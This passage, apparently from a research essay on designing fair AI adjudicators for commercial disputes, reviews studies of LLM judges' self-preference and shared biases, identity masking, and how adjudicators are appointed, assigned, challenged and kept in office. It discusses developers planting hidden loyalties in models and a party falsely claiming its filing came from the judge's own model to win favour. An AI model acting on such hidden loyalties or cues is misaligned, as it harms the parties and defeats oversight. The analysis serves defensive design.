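This evidence is weaker for an adjudicator that decides alone. The swap changed one vote out of three, and that vote affects the outcome only when the other two disagree. The judges also had a written account of the danger in each scenario, which left less room for their own preferences than a dispute over an ambiguous order would.

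Keeman and Keeman (2026) argue the opposite in *aipsy-judge*. Their company, Keido Labs, makes a judge for the psychological safety of chatbots, and they say only an independent third party can defensibly do this job. They had small or mid-sized models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write 3,000 replies in mental-health, companion and coaching conversations, then had all three score every reply. Google's model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave its own family's replies 4.14 out of 5, while the other two judges gave the same replies 3.16 on average. The paper calls this gap a self-preference premium of 0.99. The other two judges were slightly harsh on their own families.

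Much of that premium is general leniency. The Gemini judge's average score across all replies was 4.56, higher than its average for its own family. With each company's replies weighted equally, it also scored replies from the other judges' companies about 0.56 higher than the other judges did. Subtracting this leaves a bias of roughly 0.4 towards its own family, which is still large but less than half the full premium.

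Keido's judge is also less separate from the AI companies than the argument requires. It is a version of Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, that Keido retrained on a weighted blend of the three commercial judges' scores. A psychologist's ratings guided the weights, but that psychologist works for the lab and helped design the test. Keeman and Keeman disclose this. They also acknowledge that their judge beats any single commercial judge by construction, because they built the target it is measured against. The judge does operate separately from the three companies, since it runs on a customer's own machine, where none of them can read the cases or change the model.

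The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. They used different Gemini models, and Shang's panel answered a yes-or-no question with the danger spelled out, while Keeman's judges graded qualities such as empathy. One related judge is a smaller risk for a designer who can write precise criteria and use judges from several developers than for one who must rely on a single model to decide what is fair.

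### Hiding who the parties are

A designer can remove names that might sway an adjudicator. The best evidence for doing so comes from *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), in which ten recent models picked 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 and then scored one another's picks. Because the models chose from ready-made sentences, writing style could not sway the judges.

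When the picks had no labels, self-preference disappeared after Chae and colleagues controlled for pick quality and each judge's strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. They then labeled each set of picks as either the judge's own or another language model's. The "own" label alone raised the average score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, relative to the other label. The effect was the same when the label was false, and all ten judges showed it. In a second test, on research proposals, the label had a smaller effect on the overall score, about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and the "own" label slightly lowered feasibility scores.

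So an adjudicator should not see which model each party uses. The result on false labels also suggests that the hotel's agent might gain by saying in its filing that it runs on the same model as the arbitrator, even if that were false. Software that prepares the file can replace names with "buyer" and "seller" and remove such remarks. The parties should still disclose their models to the person or program that assigns the case, so that it can avoid choosing a related model as the judge.

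Hiding names works less well when the text reveals its author. In Chae's study, a simple classifier identified which of the ten models had made a set of picks 50.7% of the time without any prose, against 10% by chance. Real filings contain far more clues. Li and colleagues found that a small trained classifier could tell their three students apart with 82.4% accuracy. The judges themselves did little better than chance at recognising their students' text, but they still favoured those students. An adjudicator that cannot identify a party may therefore still be influenced by the party's style.

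Rewriting the filings can reduce the bias. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), replacing two words of an answer with synonyms made judges less likely to recognise it as their own. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers, removing their style cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0% for one pair of judges, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for another. On a separate set of human-labelled comparisons, paraphrasing did not reduce the bias, while adjusting the judge's scores using a held-out sample cut it by more than half.

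Rewriting is also risky when the exact wording is evidence. In the booking case, a helpful paraphrase might add the state that the order left out. The wording of the agent's reasoning log matters too. A sensible compromise is to rewrite only the arguments and leave the order, the contract and the logs unchanged except for masked names. Whoever does the rewriting influences what the adjudicator reads, so they need to be as separate from the parties as the adjudicator is.

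In other cases the facts identify a party whatever the wording. A complaint that OpenAI's shopping agent ignored its spending limit can't be explained without describing the agent, and a chain with unusual booking terms may be just as easy to recognise. Masking offers little protection in these cases, so the designer has to choose a model whose developer has no stake in the answer.

### Loyalties that somebody planted

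The biases found so far could all be accidental. Finke and Casper's experiment doesn't show whether a company wanted its models to protect it, whether the models picked up the habit from training text such as employees' own writing, or whether they developed it unprompted. A developer could also train a model to favour a chosen beneficiary and keep quiet about it. Kwon and colleagues (2026), whom Finke and Casper cite, argue that companies may be tempted to do this as models take on more important decisions.

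Loyalty can also come from a model's instructions, where it is easier to find. Finke and Casper recount how xAI's head of engineering acknowledged a change to the instructions of Grok, the company's chatbot, that blocked sources saying Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Publishing an adjudicator's instructions would expose a line like that, but not a loyalty trained into the model, which ordinary use might not reveal either. Finke and Casper needed about 4,600 answers from Anthropic's three models to measure their mild lean. A planted loyalty could be even harder to find if it affected only cases involving one particular company.

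Choosing another developer helps if the original developer is the one most likely to benefit from a hidden loyalty in the model. It helps less if the beneficiary is a large customer or someone who has tampered with the training data, because the new developer may have the same customer or use the same data. Requiring models from two or three developers to agree prevents one compromised model from deciding a case alone. Masking the parties' names removes the most obvious cue the model could use to favor one of them, although a party that knew of the loyalty could put another cue in its filing.

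### What a new developer brings along

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, and some may also draw on one another's models. A news story in Finke and Casper's collection reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data. If the accusation is true, the DeepSeek judge that Shang and colleagues used in place of GPT-5.4 was less independent of OpenAI's models than its separate developer would suggest.

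Models can also resemble one another without any such history. Awuni and colleagues cite Goel and others (2025), who found that judges favour models that behave like themselves. They also cite a paper by Kohli (2026) whose title equates nine judges with two effective votes because their errors overlap. Statistical tests can estimate how much two models' errors overlap, and a designer should have that estimate before treating models from three companies as independent judges.

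Keeman and Keeman's data show three commercial judges making the same error. The rubric called for lower scores when a reply sounded warm but showed no real understanding, yet all three judges tended to give such replies 4 or 5 for empathy where the psychologist gave 1 or 2. On one reply to a user who was holding blades, the best of the three gave 4 and the psychologist gave 0. Keeman and Keeman attribute this to training that rewarded all three models for pleasing people. No reweighting of the three judges' scores could recover the psychologist's view, and Keeman and Keeman's own judge, which learned from those scores, made the same error.

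An adjudicator of commercial disputes could have the same kind of problem. If models from every developer have learned the same bias towards sellers from the web, the business would gain nothing by asking for a different company's model. Correcting the bias would require rulings from people who know the trade, because a model trained on other models' verdicts would learn the same bias.

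## Choosing how adjudicators are appointed and cases assigned

A list of acceptable models and operators still leaves someone to decide which will hear the hotel dispute. The hotel chain could name an adjudicator in its booking terms. The chain and the business could each strike names from a list until one remains. An outside body, such as a regulator, could appoint an adjudicator, or software could draw one at random from a standing pool.

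Researchers have studied versions of all four procedures among human arbitrators and judges. Applying their results to AI adjudicators is an inference, but a reasonable one where financial incentives explain the results, because an AI adjudicator's operator also earns more when parties keep choosing it.

### When one party chooses

Suppose an operator charges $5 a case and a hotel chain brings it 20,000 cases a year. If a ruling against the chain makes the chain 1% less likely to choose this adjudicator in future, the operator can expect to lose 200 cases a year, or $1,000, after earning $5 from the ruling. The buyer in the dispute may never have another, so a ruling against the buyer costs the operator almost nothing. Changing the fee wouldn't help, because the expected yearly loss from ruling against the chain would still be 200 times the fee.

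The operator can act on this incentive just by keeping the version of its model that loses the fewest customers, without ordering anyone to favour hotels.

Disputes over internet domain names show what can happen when one side chooses who appoints the arbitrator. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates these names, lets trademark owners complain about people who register a name that infringes their trademark. The complainant picks an approved company to handle the case. That company appoints a single arbitrator unless either side asks for a panel of three, in which case each side appoints one member and has some say over the third. Klement and Neeman (2012), in *Does Information about Arbitrators' Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy?*, recount a 2002 study in which Michael Geist found that complainants won just over 83% of cases before one arbitrator and 60% before three.

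The companies said they assigned single arbitrators at random. Geist doubted this, because some arbitrators heard far more cases than others and were much more likely to rule for complainants. ICANN and some of the arbitrators disputed the findings. Part of the gap may also come from differences in which cases go to panels, since a registrant with a good defence has more reason to ask for one.

International arbitration commonly uses panels of this kind, with one arbitrator from each side and a neutral chair. The appointing party can gain by picking someone who already agrees with it (a selection effect), and the arbitrator may also start to favour whoever made the appointment (an affiliation effect). Past rulings can't separate the two, so Puig and Strezhnev (2017) ran an experiment in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*. They gave arbitration professionals a short invented dispute and asked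 who should pay the costs. They told some, chosen at random, that one of the parties had appointed them, and gave others a blind appointment, which doesn't reveal who made it.

*Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators* (Puig, Wolters Kluwer) reports an experiment with 266 participants. Those appointed by a party were about 20 percentage points more likely to make the other side pay. This suggests that appointment alone can sway an experienced professional who has nothing to gain. However, the experiment couldn't show how one member's bias affects a ruling by three people, and a hypothetical question is a weak substitute for a long case.

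Puig recommends blind appointments, which are easy to arrange for software because the operator can leave the appointing party's name out of the file. Nobody has measured an affiliation effect in language models, but a label about authorship changed their scores in Chae's experiment, so leaving the name out is a sensible precaution. Blinding does not stop a party from selecting a favourable adjudicator. If the hotel chain has tested ten models and appoints the one most favourable to hotels, it benefits even if the file omits its name.

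### When both parties strike names

Both sides can remove names so that neither can choose an arbitrator who favors it. If ten arbitrators are ranked by how much they favor hotels over buyers, and each side strikes the four it likes least, only the middle two remain. An arbitrator who wants work therefore has a reason to stay near the middle.

The economist Orley Ashenfelter and his colleagues argued in 1992 that this pressure makes arbitrators "statistically exchangeable", so the parties can expect much the same ruling from any of them. Several studies found this pattern, mostly in disputes between unions and employers, where both sides know the arbitrators well.

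Joint choice can still go wrong when both sides are well informed, because honesty isn't always the best strategy. In a common version, each side secretly strikes two of five candidates and ranks the other three, and the candidate with the best combined rank gets the case. If both sides know that one candidate is unqualified, each may use its strikes on other candidates and expect the other side to strike the unqualified one, who could then remain on the list.

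*On the Selection of Arbitrators* (De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight, 2014) proposes shortlisting instead. One side picks three of the five names, and the other chooses one of those three. The first side does best by listing its favourite of the other side's top three names alongside the other side's two least favourite names. The second side then chooses the name the first side wanted, which both can accept.

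De Clippel and colleagues tested both procedures on 158 students, who played 40 rounds for small sums of money. Under strike-and-rank, only 26% to 50% of students reported their preferences honestly, depending on how the two sides' preferences conflicted. They counted a result as bad if another option suited both students better or if either student got less than their middle choice. When preferences were directly opposed, bad results fell from 27% under strike-and-rank to 18% under shortlisting. In the other three set-ups, they fell from 9% to 3%, 21% to 10%, and 12% to 11%, though the last difference could easily be chance.

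Shortlisting would suit AI agents, since it takes only a coin toss to decide who goes first and then two messages. But the theory assumes that each side knows the candidates and what the other side thinks of them. That is reasonable for a union and an employer who have dealt with each other for years, but much less so for a business that has one dispute with a hotel chain.

### When one party knows more

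The best evidence on unequal knowledge comes from the US securities industry. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) studied 4,699 disputes between investors and financial advisers from 1998 to 2019. Nearly all US brokers' contracts require arbitration, so firms can't send their weaker cases to one forum and their stronger ones to another. FINRA, which regulates brokers, gives both sides a randomly generated list of arbitrators. For much of the period the list had ten names, and from 2007 each side could strike up to four and rank the rest. An outside accounting firm checked that the lists were random.

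Egan and colleagues estimated how generous each arbitrator was relative to others who heard similar cases in the same place and time. Adding the arbitrator's identity to their model raised the share of variation in awards it explained from 19% to 55%. Much of that increase comes from fitting a separate effect for each of thousands of arbitrators, since the model still explained 37% when arbitrators were randomly reassigned to cases. The differences between arbitrators remained large after a correction for noise. An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the sum claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000.

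The full list was available for 536 cases, so arbitrators competing for the same job could be compared. Those with below-average awards were about 50% more likely to get the case than those with above-average awards. If both sides had been equally good at striking names, an arbitrator's leaning would not have affected their chance of selection.

Experience probably explains the gap. In a 2019 summary of an earlier draft, Egan and colleagues reported that the average firm had taken part in about 100 cases, while most consumers have no more than one in their lives. Brokerage firms reportedly keep private lists of arbitrators to strike. Investors who hired a lawyer specialising in these cases got arbitrators whose awards were about 8 points higher than those of arbitrators who heard investors without a lawyer. When FINRA limited the number of strikes in 2007, the firms' advantage fell by more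 than half.

Comparing names on one list can't reveal whether the whole pool has moved towards the industry. To estimate this, Egan and colleagues modelled what an arbitrator stands to gain from each possible award:

U = Γ(a) × (fee − θ|a − b|)

Here a is the share of the claim that the arbitrator awards, and b is the share they believe is fair. The weight θ measures how much they dislike departing from that belief, and Γ(a) is their chance of getting the case. Firms know each arbitrator's habits and strike the four most generous of the ten, while consumers, who don't know them, strike at random. Those four therefore have no chance of getting the case, and each of the other six has a one-in-six chance.

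Every arbitrator therefore gains by being slightly less generous than the competition. If they cared only about money (θ = 0), they would all make the lowest possible award. They would also be statistically exchangeable, because they would all rule alike. Adjudicators can thus agree with one another even when competition has biased them all toward one side.

Real arbitrators care about fairness, and Egan and colleagues estimated how much from the rise in awards after the 2007 reform. The typical arbitrator would cut an award by one percentage point for an extra $100 in income. In their model, consumers would receive 61% of what they claimed if neither side had a say in choosing the arbitrator, compared with 53% under the current system, a difference of about $60,000 on an average claim. Firms' better use of their strikes accounts for roughly 60% of that difference, and competition among arbitrators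 for the other 40%. Because the $60,000 comes from a model rather than a comparison of two working systems, it is less certain than the finding that arbitrators friendlier to the industry get more cases.

The table gives the model's predictions for several reforms.

| Change to the current system | Effect on the average award, as a share of the claim |
|---|---|
| Neither side has a say in the choice | Up 8 points |
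| Consumers know as much as firms | Up about 7 points |
| Lists have 15 names instead of 10, with the same number of strikes | Up 3.7 points |
| Each side gets six strikes instead of four | Down 6 points |
| Arbitrators' fees double | Down 6 points |

Extra strikes and higher fees would help consumers if consumers knew the arbitrators. But when only the firm knows them, more strikes give the firm more control, and higher fees make arbitrators more eager to please it. Even a well-informed consumer faces this problem, because arbitrators have already adjusted to a market in which most consumers know nothing about them.

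When everyone in the model is informed, joint choice produces about the same average award as random assignment, and awards vary much less from one arbitrator to another. A designer who can give both sides equal knowledge therefore has good reason to let them choose.

### What a party can learn about a model

Parties can learn far more about an AI adjudicator than about a human one. A hotel chain with 20,000 old disputes could run them all through every model on the list and count how often each ruled for hotels, but a business with only one dispute has no old cases to run.

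A small test on real disputes suggests that this would be worth the effort for the chain. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* (2026) describes 99 complaints by customers of Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, about matters such as disputed charges and failed transfers. Human jurors at Kleros had already ruled on them. ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 received the same instructions and decision rules as the jurors. ChatGPT ruled for the consumer in 3 cases and Claude in 14, which was closer to the jurors' total.

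When a newer version, Claude Opus 4.8, decided the same disputes, it changed 11 rulings, ten of them in the company's favour. Lemon's success rate rose from 86% to 95%. If the two versions were equally inclined to favour the company, a split at least as uneven as ten to one would occur only about 1% of the time.

The newer version applied the burden of proof more strictly. In one case, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no evidence that the customer had authorised it. The older version treated this as a strong case of fraud. The newer one also found Lemon's defence weak but ruled that the customer hadn't proved the claim.

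The test shows that a company could predict which model would suit it and write that model into its contracts. The test can't show which model was right, because the newer version may have applied the burden of proof more consistently and the human jurors were not an authoritative standard.

The article's three writers all work for or help oversee Kleros, which sells dispute resolution. They recommend large panels chosen at random, and Kleros already sends disputes to randomly selected panels of jurors. They have published the data, so others can check the counts.

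Publishing every model's record might solve the problem of unequal knowledge, but Klement and Neeman show that publishing arbitrators' records can make their rulings less accurate. In their model, an arbitrator earns a fee, b, for each case and values a correct ruling at 1. Suppose the parties suspect the arbitrator of favouring employers, and the employer in the first case deserves to win. Ruling for the employer is worth 1 but confirms the suspicion, so the arbitrator gets no second case. Ruling against the employer forfeits that 1 but leads to a second case worth 1 + b, so the arbitrator does better by ruling wrongly. In the full model, publishing records improves accuracy when fees are low but can reduce it when they are high.

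An operator could respond in the same way by adjusting its model until buyers and sellers each win half the time, regardless of who deserves to win. This problem arises because a tally of wins doesn't show whether the rulings were correct. Klement and Neeman say that information about accuracy would help without creating this problem, but it is rarely available for human arbitrators.

This information would be easier to get for models. Experts could agree on the right answers to a few hundred test disputes. The body that keeps the list could then give those disputes to every candidate and publish how often each one erred and which side gained from the errors. The test disputes would have to stay secret and change regularly, or operators would train on them. Buyers would still need software or an adviser to use the results, but they wouldn't need 20,000 old cases.

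### When an outside body appoints

Having an outside body appoint adjudicators prevents the parties from competing over the choice, but the body's own interests then matter. Pakistan provides unusually good evidence because in 2010 it moved the power to appoint High Court judges from the president to a commission of judges.

The government won about 50% of its cases before the reform and about 40% afterwards. That comparison alone proves little, because the country had returned to democratic rule two years earlier and other laws changed at about the same time. *The impact of Presidential appointment of judges* (Mehmood, 2021) therefore uses the rule that judges retire at 62 to isolate the reform's effect. Some groups of judges had members who happened to turn 62 in 2010, and the new commission chose their replacements. Other groups had no such vacancies and kept the judges presidents had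 chosen. The paper compares rulings by these groups in about 8,500 cases from 1986 to 2019.

For every 10% rise in the number of judges chosen by the commission, the government's success rate fell by about 2 percentage points. Judges the president appointed to replace those who retired in the three years before the reform had no such effect, so the arrival of new judges alone doesn't explain the drop. The commission's judges also decided cases faster and were more likely to rule on the facts rather than on technicalities. Hashimoto, Park and Wu (2024) reran the analysis for *Computational Reproducibility of "The Impact of Presidential Appointment of Judges"* and found only minor errors that didn't change the results.

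The reform changed who became a judge but not how judges could lose their jobs. Judges chosen by the commission were about 35% less likely to have run for political office. This suggests that secure tenure doesn't make up for a biased appointment, because a government doesn't need to threaten a judge who already agrees with it.

The effect appeared in disputes over land seizures and human rights, where the government had the most at stake, but not in ordinary criminal cases. AI adjudicators could show the same pattern. If hotels' largest supplier chose the adjudicators, their rulings might look fair in disputes over late refunds but not in disputes over the supplier's standard contract.

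Designers shouldn't adopt Pakistan's solution of letting judges choose judges if the judges are models. The experiments on family preference suggest that a panel of Qwen models might pick more Qwen models. A board of people would be safer, with equal numbers of seats for buyers' and sellers' organisations and some for experts with no business in the market. A buyers' organisation would see enough disputes to learn how each model rules, but a single buyer can't. The Romanian labour case showed why these organisations shouldn't also be able to end an adjudicator's term or offer it other work.

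The board should approve the pool of adjudicators in advance and leave the assignment of individual cases to chance. If it chose an adjudicator after seeing who the parties were, it could favour a friend as easily as a party could.

### Drawing the adjudicator at random

Random assignment removes the incentive in the $5 example, as long as the chain can't withdraw its cases from the whole system. A ruling against the chain doesn't affect how many future cases the operator receives. But the parties have to trust the draw, and an operator's assurance isn't enough, as the argument over ICANN's arbitrators shows. A verifiable draw lets anyone check the result:

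1. The board publishes a numbered list of the 20 adjudicators in the pool, with the exact version of each model.
2. A party files its complaint, and software computes a short fingerprint of the text.
3. A public source that neither party controls then publishes a random number.
4. The software combines the fingerprint with the random number, divides the result by 20 and uses the remainder to pick a name.
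5. Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the calculation.

The order matters because a party that knew the number before filing could reword its complaint to draw a friendly adjudicator, as a dishonest keyholder could in Stone's protocol. If the board could change the list after seeing the number, it could move a friendly adjudicator into the place that the number selects.

A party can also get around a fair random draw by repeating it. Suppose five of the 20 adjudicators favour hotels. A hotel that could withdraw and refile its complaint would have a 25% chance of drawing one of them on the first try and a 58% chance within three tries. A refiled dispute should therefore go back to the same adjudicator. The rules should also limit an operator's right to decline cases, because assignment is no longer random if an operator hears only the cases it likes.

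Counting each adjudicator's cases is a simple way to check whether the assignment rules are working. If 1,000 disputes are assigned at random among 20 adjudicators, each should hear about 50. Chance alone would rarely take any of them above 70, so a count of 90 would need an explanation.

### How much a panel helps

Drawing several adjudicators at random makes it harder for a few compromised ones to decide a case. If five members of a pool of 20 are compromised, a single draw picks one of them 25% of the time. They would hold a majority on 14% of possible three-member panels (160 of 1,140) and 7% of possible five-member panels (1,126 of 15,504).

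The benefit depends on the influenced members being a minority of the pool.

| Influenced members in a pool of 20 | One adjudicator | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 14% | 7% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 60% | 66% | 70% |

Once more than half of the pool is influenced, a larger panel makes a biased ruling more likely. A party that controls the pool can cause this without tampering with the draw. If it already influences five of the 20 members, it needs to replace only five neutral members with influenced ones to reach an even chance of a biased ruling, and every later draw will still pass the check.

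An operator could raise its chance of being assigned a case by registering many adjudicators under different names. One safeguard is to draw an operator at random first and then one of its adjudicators. Suppose one operator runs 15 of the 20 adjudicators and five others run one each. A draw among all 20 picks the large operator 75% of the time, but a draw by operator picks it only one time in six. This works only if the board checks who owns each operator, since a company could otherwise set up 15 subsidiaries and register each as a separate operator.

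Panels also fail when all the models lean the same way, even if nobody has influenced them. In the Lemon test, ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the consumer in 3 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 5. A pool of models like these would rule for the company about 95% of the time, whichever ones the software drew. If that was too often, a panel of a hundred wouldn't correct it. Wolters Kluwer's article suggests that large panels might average out the biases of individual models and make challenge procedures unnecessary. Averaging could reduce biases that differ from model to model, but not one that all the models share.

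For example, Xu's fact-checking study *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested a panel of three models on 150 claims for which a public dataset recorded conflicting evidence. The models could answer "conflicting" and were instructed not to choose a side in such cases, but the panel still chose a side on 28 claims. One of these was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but was less clear for patients with lung disease who wore a mask for a long time. The panel rejected the claim with an average confidence of 96%. Xu points out that majority voting reinforces any bias the members share.

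When both sides of a dispute have a point, the fair result might be to split the money. If the models all tend to avoid judging the evidence balanced, adding more of them will instead produce a confident ruling for one side.

Discussion among the models can also produce agreement that looks more convincing than it is. In October 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok served as jurors in a mock robbery trial at the University of North Carolina and unanimously acquitted a teenager, according to UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025). In the real case on which the trial was based, the judge had found the defendant guilty. One case can't show whether the models or the judge was right, and because the models deliberated together, their votes aren't three separate opinions. A panel should record each member's first vote before discussion, so that the parties can see how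 much the members agreed independently.

### Disclosure, challenge and recusal

A fair draw can still pick an adjudicator with a tie to one of the parties. Human arbitrators disclose such ties, and parties can object. Wolters Kluwer's article similarly proposes disclosing the model and version in every case and having a procedure for challenging a model whose known leaning gives reasonable grounds for suspicion.

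Disclosure alone doesn't achieve much. FINRA already sends investors a report on each arbitrator's jobs, conflicts of interest and past cases. Egan and colleagues used these reports to work out which arbitrators are generous, but they think few investors would make the effort to do the same. A buyer with a $250 dispute won't read 20 disclosures about models and their operators.

Before each draw, software can compare the parties with every adjudicator's declared developer, operator, owners and largest customers, and remove any adjudicator with a match. This automates recusal, in which an adjudicator steps aside from a case because of a conflict of interest. Human judges often make this decision themselves, but it would be unwise to leave it to a model, which may not have information about who operates it or which companies its operator serves.

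Automatic recusal catches only the ties that operators have declared, so the parties also need a way to challenge an adjudicator after the draw. Klement and Neeman distinguish a challenge for cause, which requires a good reason, from a free veto, which requires none. In their model, a free veto improves accuracy when some arbitrators favour one side and some favour the other. It can reduce accuracy when all the suspected bias favours one side, because that side uses its vetoes on the fairest arbitrators.

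If the hotel chain could remove eight of the 15 neutral members from the pool of 20 without giving a reason, its five friends would hold a majority on 31% of five-member panels, up from 7%. Challenges should therefore require evidence, and software should draw any replacement from the whole remaining pool.

The evidence for removing a model should concern ties to a party or errors on the test disputes. A low success rate for buyers isn't enough, because buyers may have brought it many weak complaints. If parties could remove a model for its success rates alone, its operator would again have a reason to make it rule wrongly in some cases to even them out.

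A challenge also needs a deadline, soon after the draw and before any ruling. Otherwise, the hotel could wait and object only if it lost. The deadline should not apply to a tie that the operator concealed, because a party may not discover it until much later. The dispute should then go to a new panel, and the operator that hid the tie should pay for the new panel.

Someone other than the challenged adjudicator or its operator should decide whether a challenge succeeds, since the operator may lose business if it does. The board that approved the pool is better placed, but it may be reluctant to admit that it approved the wrong model. For small disputes, the cheapest solution is to grant the first challenge whenever the evidence is plausible, since replacing one model with another costs very little. A stricter review by people can wait until a party challenges a second time or several parties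 raise the same objection to one model.

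## Setting the adjudicator's term and controlling changes to its model

Drawing an adjudicator at random protects the parties only if that adjudicator stays the same until it rules. An operator that can quietly update a model, or retire it after an unwelcome ruling, can influence rulings without interfering with the draw. Human courts deal with this through secure tenure, which stops anyone from removing a judge over a ruling.

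Whoever decides whether a judge stays in office can affect rulings in two ways. As with arbitrators, an appointer can keep the judges who already agree with it and drop the rest. It can also create an incentive, because a judge who wants another term may rule to please whoever grants it. This incentive may not affect a model, which may not care whether it stays in office, but the model's operator can still influence rulings by choosing which models to keep.

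### The end of reappointment in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights has one judge from each member state, who sits whenever someone brings a case against that state. In 2010 a reform replaced the judges' renewable six-year terms with non-renewable nine-year terms. It applied at once to judges already on the court, so researchers could compare the same people before and after.

Stiansen made this comparison in *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights* and found that sitting judges became significantly less likely to side with the state that had nominated them once it was clear that they couldn't be reappointed. Selection can't easily explain the change, because the states had chosen these judges before the reform. Some career pressure probably remained, since a judge in a final term may still need another job. Stiansen notes that a government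 can reward loyalty with a different prestigious post.

Votes are an awkward measure of independence, because a judge's vote against their own state may be wrong. *Judicial independence and impartiality* (Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy, 2023) therefore studied the arguments in separate opinions, which individual judges can publish alongside the court's judgment. After the reform, judges wrote more separate opinions, and more of these opinions criticised the judge's own state while fewer defended it. Judges on non-renewable terms were also more likely to treat a violation as a systemic problem and to advise their state on how to fix it.

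*Gender and judging revisited* (2024) studied the same reform and found that female judges supported their appointing authority more often than male judges did, but only while reappointment was possible. The paper's explanation is that women face more bias in selection throughout their careers, which makes them more inclined to support whoever controls their appointment. If so, renewal puts the most pressure on people with the fewest alternatives. Among AI operators, that might be a small firm that only adjudicates disputes, rather than a large developer that handles them as a sideline.

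### Renewal at the EU's Court of Justice

Judges on the EU's Court of Justice serve renewable six-year terms, and the court has a reputation for unusual independence. In practice, each government picks one judge. The court issues a single judgment without revealing how each judge voted, so a government can't punish a judge for a particular vote.

*Are Judges on Per Curiam Courts Ideological?* (Cheruvu, 2024) tested whether judges favoured their governments anyway. It focused on the rapporteur, the judge who drafts the judgment, and used governments' written observations on how the court should rule. The data covered 5,434 legal issues from 1960 to 1994. A side was 7.4 percentage points more likely to win when the rapporteur's own government backed it, after controlling for the type of case, other governments' views and the individual rapporteur.

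Cheruvu then looked at what happened after a different party took over the government. A judge seeking reappointment would have a reason to please the new government, but a judge who had only shared the old government's views would not. Panels were no more likely to side with the new government. This suggests that judges agreed with governments because governments had chosen like-minded judges, and that secret votes weakened the incentive to rule in a government's favor.

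Secret votes did not stop governments from selecting judges on political grounds. *Shaping the Bench* (Hermansen and Naurin, 2026) examines which judges governments kept, and a 2023 draft by Hermansen and Naurin describes all 248 potential reappointments from 1952 to 2020. A judge was significantly less likely to be reappointed if the government's politics had moved away from those of the government that first appointed them. The new government could guess a judge's views from the politics of the government that had chosen them, without seeing any votes.

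Governments also rewarded performance. Judges who had held many influential positions within the court were more likely to keep their seats, but only when the court assigned those positions selectively. Positions assigned by chance or routine revealed little about a judge's ability. Hermansen and Naurin conclude that renewable terms don't simply reduce independence, since governments rely partly on the court's own assessment of its members.

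This finding is compatible with Stiansen's because the studies measured different things. Stiansen measured how judges ruled on a court where governments could see their votes, while Hermansen and Naurin measured which judges governments kept on a court where they couldn't. Renewal can reward good work if the appointer can measure quality. An adjudicator's accuracy on secret test disputes would be a useful measure, but the number of cases it has heard would not be if cases are assigned at random.

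### Sentencing before elections

Researchers can also isolate the incentive by following an elected American trial judge through a term. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, analysed 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in Pennsylvania, where judges face a yes-or-no vote every ten years, with no opponent. Sentences were about three months longer when a judge's vote was imminent than when the judge had just won one, and the median sentence was about 12 months. The pattern held when Huber and Gordon compared each judge's sentences only with others by the same judge. They attribute at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of prison time in these cases to approaching elections.

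They argue that every judge is safer being harsh because of what voters hear. Most voters know almost nothing about trial judges, but police officers and victims' groups publicise sentences that look too light, while hardly anyone publicises sentences that look too harsh. Even the harshest judges became harsher as the vote approached, and the effect was largest in the most liberal districts, so the average change was not just the result of lenient judges moving towards stricter voters.

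An AI operator could face equally lopsided complaints. A hotel chain can protest about every case it loses, while a buyer who loses $250 may tell nobody. An operator that only wanted to avoid complaints would gradually come to favour hotels without intending to.

Berdejó and Yuchtman (2013), in *Crime, punishment, and politics*, found a similar pattern in Washington State, where sentences for serious crimes were about 10% longer at the end of a judge's political cycle than at the beginning. Judges also exceeded the range in the sentencing guidelines 50% more often by the end of the cycle. Much of the extra severity therefore came from judges' discretionary decisions.

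*Rules Versus Norms* (Dippel and Poyker, 2021) used data from ten states and confirmed the cycle in Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina, but found no statistically significant cycle in the other seven. The best predictor of whether a state had a cycle was how often sitting judges faced a challenger. This doesn't fully explain the difference, since 31% to 37% of races had a challenger in Alabama, Kentucky and Tennessee, which had no significant cycle, much the same as in Washington and North Carolina, which did. The finding still suggests that a designer should ask how often an operator or board actually replaces adjudicators, as well as whether the rules allow it.

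### What secure tenure changed in England

England's Act of Settlement of 1701 gave judges tenure during good behaviour, so the Crown could no longer dismiss them at will. Klerman and Mahoney (2005), in *The Value of Judicial Independence*, measured abnormal returns, which are share price movements beyond what investors would normally expect, at critical points in the passage of laws on judges' tenure and pay. The early eighteenth-century legislation on tenure coincided with large, statistically significant gains. Other statutes had positive but generally insignificant effects. Investors seem to have valued secure judges, although they also had reason to welcome the Act because it settled the succession to the throne.

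Secure tenure may also have had a drawback. *Did the Independence of Judges Reduce Legal Development in England, 1600–1800?* (Murrell, 2021) measures the quality of a judge's decisions by how often they were later cited. The title of the working paper, *Judicial Tenure and the Slowing of Legal Development in England, 1600-1800*, links tenure to slower legal development. Citations are an imperfect measure because a sound ruling on a settled point may attract none. The possible drawback is still relevant to AI adjudicators, because an operator with a guaranteed term has less reason to look for faults in its model.

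### Ways around a fixed term

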